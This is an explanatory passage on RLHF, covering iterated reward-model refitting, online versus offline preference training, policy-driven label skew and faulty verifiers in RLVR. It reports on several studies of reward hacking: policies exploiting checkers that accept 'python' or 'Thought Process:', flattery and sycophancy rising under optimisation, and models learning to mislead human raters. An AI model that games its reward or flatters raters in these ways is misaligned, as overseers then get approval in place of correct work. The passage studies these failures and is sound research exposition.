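Keeping a policy close to its data limits the damage from a wrong score but doesn't correct it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent corrects the score by trying actions and seeing the results. Gulcehre and colleagues point out that overestimates even help, because they lead the agent to try the overrated actions more often.

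Developers can run a similar loop in RLHF. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes repeating RLHF over several rounds, as developers have done for Claude and Llama models. After each round, people compare new responses from the updated policy, and developers refit the reward model.

### What new comparisons correct

In the earlier Best-of-N example, one response in a thousand was a worthless trap with the highest score. Raters would see about one trap in 1,000 responses from the reference policy, but about 630 in 1,000 responses chosen by Best-of-N with N = 1,000. Once the raters reject these traps, the refitted reward model stops rewarding them.

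The loop is worse at finding responses that the reward model underrates, because the policy rarely produces them and so raters rarely see them. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* notes that online sampling usually relies on the policy's own randomness to find new responses. An agent in ordinary reinforcement learning has the same difficulty.

New comparisons don't correct flattery either, if 60% of raters' choices still favor it. The refitted reward model again gives flattery a lead of 0.405. With β = 0.2, a policy that starts each round from the original reference policy flatters about 65% of the time after every round. If each round starts from the previous round's policy and measures the KL penalty from there, the odds of flattery multiply by 7.6 each time, and its rate rises from 20% to 65%, 94% and then 99%. An agent that tried the double dose would see the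 patient's true outcome, but a policy that tries flattery only gets the raters' opinion again.

### Four rounds of RLHF

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measures how well repeated rounds of feedback work when the labels are correct by definition. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the raters. In each of four rounds, it compared responses that the latest policy gave to 1,000 instructions, and the team trained a much smaller reward model on those comparisons.

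The gap between learned and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, gold scores turned negative once the policy passed a KL divergence of about 200, but by the fourth they stayed positive even at large KL divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some overoptimization remained, and in every round the learned and gold score distributions moved apart again once the policy had drifted far enough from the responses in the latest comparisons.

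Reward models performed best when trained on comparisons from all rounds together. Training on only the newest comparisons, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well, probably in part because these approaches used less data.

Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model, partly because their responses had become less varied. The policy had 410 million parameters, and larger models may recover more easily.

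Because the gold model defined quality, this experiment could only show the correction of estimation error. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studied training rounds in which models supplied the new labels. The starting comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had rated the responses. In later rounds, either a separate reward model or the policy's own implicit reward picked the winners. The mix of features in the responses, such as their style and tone, moved further from that of the starting data with each round. The team reduced this drift by assigning preferred features to new prompts in the same proportions as in the starting data.

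### New responses with old scores

The word "online" can be misleading in RLHF because it often means only that the policy trains on its own new responses. A reward model fitted to old comparisons still scores those responses, without any new human judgments.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether this kind of online training helps. They pointed out that in ordinary reinforcement learning an online agent receives the true reward, so it is expected to outperform an offline one, whereas in RLHF online and offline training depend on the same human comparisons.

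The experiments used the same loss function, IPO, for offline and online training. The offline version trained the policy on a fixed set of compared responses. The online version sampled pairs of responses from the current policy and used a learned preference model to choose the winner. A larger gold model provided the original labels and evaluated the results on four public datasets. Both versions eventually overoptimized, but the online version generally won more often at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on every dataset.

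Online training sees a wider range of responses, but this seems to explain only part of its advantage over offline training. The team saved everything an online run had generated, shuffled it, and trained offline on the shuffled data. This barely helped, except on one dataset of chatbot conversations. The range of responses mattered more with a simpler loss that only imitated the winning responses, where the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Offline training on responses from an already excellent policy did not close the gap either. Having at least one response in each pair come from the starting policy helped more.

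Most runs used models with 770 million parameters, which is small by today's standards, but the gap remained at 11 billion. Fresh samples made optimization work better, but the preference model's measured accuracy fell during an online run as the policy moved away from the original comparisons.

### Why fitting a reward model first can help

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked how training a reward model first could help, when direct methods such as DPO fit the policy to the comparisons in one step. Processing data can't add information about what people prefer, and the extra step may lose some. They proved that, under idealized conditions, both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions.

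In practice, GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the online results. Both routes used DPO to train Pythia models to write summaries, so only the training data differed. For the online route, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new pair. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already gone through offline DPO on the same human comparisons.

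Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply make optimization easier. Swamy and colleagues favor another explanation, that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a model can learn the reward from just enough examples to recognize that paths which reach the exit without hitting a wall are better, but to learn the policy directly it needs evidence about the right direction in every cell. A simple reward model may therefore be easier to learn from limited data, and reinforcement learning then uses it to find the policy.

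This explanation predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is no simpler than writing. The team tested that in two ways:

- They cut the summaries to two words. Online training then improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most.
- They replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A model of this reward has to know the reference summary, and then writing a good summary is easy. Online training gave no improvement.

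With ordinary summaries, the advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the team varied the number of comparisons. It should disappear with unlimited data. The evidence comes from one kind of task, and the team says its explanation is the one that survived its tests but doesn't claim to have proven it.

The two-word experiment also points to another way response length matters in RLHF. Swamy and colleagues note that a policy fitted directly to comparisons has to learn something like a critic, with a value for every next token, while a reward model only has to score the finished response. Longer responses make those token values harder to learn, even though the training uses no Bellman backup.

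None of this corrects the reward model. A developer who wants to know whether the score is still right needs new judgments.

### When the policy's own responses shape the labels

Collecting those judgments on the policy's own responses creates another problem, because the policy determines which responses raters compare. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can strengthen behavior that raters don't want.

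The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on how to respond when a prompt contained the words "can you". About half the time it gave a good answer that mentioned "AI", and otherwise it gave a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the team used the best and worst responses to each prompt as a comparison.

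In 41.21% of these comparisons, only the winning response mentioned "AI", while only the losing response did in 0.12%. A survey of human raters gave similar figures, 36.05% and 1.31%. But GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it chose the response without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two responses had similar content.

Suppose a reward model adds q points for a good answer and k points for the word "AI". If every good answer contains the word and every poor one lacks it, the comparisons determine only the sum q + k, so a model that rewards only the word fits them as well as one that rewards only quality. The trained reward model gave the word some weight, scoring the response with "AI" higher in 76.9% of pairs with similar content.

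Optimization then raised the share of responses that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to 100% under both PPO and DPO, and from 20% to 60% under Best-of-N at N = 16. The team produced the same kind of increase in nine other behaviors, including making sexist claims, promoting particular brands and making statements about the model's own survival.

Amplification depended on how strongly the habit correlated with quality. Best-of-N raised the share of responses containing the word from 11.0% to 33.2% when those responses were only slightly better, but did not raise it when quality was about equal.

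This problem resembles the missing double dose, because the dataset lacks good answers without the word and poor answers with it. Raters shown pairs of such answers would reject the habit, so rater error isn't the cause. Collecting more data from the same policy would reproduce the gap, so the missing responses have to come from elsewhere.

Even an accurate reward model can't solve the problem alone. The team ran Best-of-N with four public reward models that scored responses without "AI" higher when the content was similar. The word still became more common, because the policy's best answers contained it. The skewed comparisons can also affect other models. PPO with a reward model trained on them raised the share of responses containing the word from 10.0% to 21.4% in a Qwen model that had no such link between the word and quality, and from 11.0% to 15.0% in a Llama model.

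Repeated rounds eventually helped. The word "AI" spread almost as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then, most new comparisons were between two responses that both contained the word. In the simplified model above, the k points cancel in such pairs, so q can be estimated from them, and k can then be estimated from the older comparisons. But response quality also rose more slowly in the fifth round, because the policy had few good answers without the word to build on.

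Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between habit and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces links strong enough to matter. None of this would require intent on the model's part.

### Testing the trained policy

Offline RL often has no safe way to test a policy before using it. A hospital can't give patients untested treatments to see whether the critic was right, and estimating the policy's value from old records is limited by the same gaps in coverage that limited training. In RLHF, a language model can answer thousands of test questions at little cost and without affecting anyone, but judging the answers is hard.

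Using the same raters for training and testing can make a worse policy look better. Suppose the new policy flatters 65% of the time and the old one 20%, and raters choose flattery over a correct answer 60% of the time. If pairs in which both policies flatter or both answer correctly count as ties, the new policy wins about 54.5% of comparisons. A test with 100 questions whose answers are known would reveal the problem, because the 45-point difference is far larger than the sampling error of about 6 percentage points.

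Known answers often also come from people, but ones who had better conditions for judging. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF raised approval much more than correctness. In their study, three to five people without a time limit had settled the answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each. The evaluators worked under a time limit and wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

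That study is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first appears. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that the training setup had cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

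When the critics gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that giving the reward model the information it needs to check an answer can remove much of the opportunity for reward hacking.

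Experts can catch problems that nobody has written a test for, as shown by some testers' doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to letting concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the measurements look good. But experts are too slow and expensive to score every response in training, and they can be wrong.

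### When a program gives the reward

For some tasks, a program can check the model's output during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the program compares a final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code against tests. This removes the raters' opinions from the reward, but the program can be faulty. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such faults and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

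Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, and that these mistakes are random. A wrong answer then earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b, so the difference is

J = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, J is 0.85. Correct answers still earn more than incorrect ones on average, so training moves in the right direction, though the signal is somewhat weaker. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the review covers, flipping the reward on 40% of questions reduced J to 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. However, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped.

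Errors that the policy can trigger are far more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues built a checker for arithmetic problems that also accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time, because doing so earned too little extra reward.

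More samples average out random mistakes but make the policy more likely to find a flaw of this kind. If the policy produces the trigger once in 10,000 responses on average, it has a 63% chance of producing it at least once in 10,000 samples and is practically certain to in 100,000. The checker then rewards the trigger every time it appears. Like the raters' preference for flattery, this error stays the same however long the policy trains.

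Flaws also occur in checkers that nobody sabotaged. Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, while software tests more often accept wrong solutions. In one audit of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, repeated attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. A language model acting as judge can be even easier to fool. One policy learned to answer with just "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases, because the judge accepted it.

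Not every flaw does harm. In a study of incomplete software tests, the training reward rose by 8.37 points more than it should have, while accuracy on new problems was practically unaffected. But developers can't distinguish this case from the "python" one by the reward alone. They need a separate check, such as a stricter set of tests kept out of training.

Developers need to keep testing the verifier on the policy's latest responses throughout training. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that, without an answer key, correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A policy that improves during training can become harder to check in the same way.
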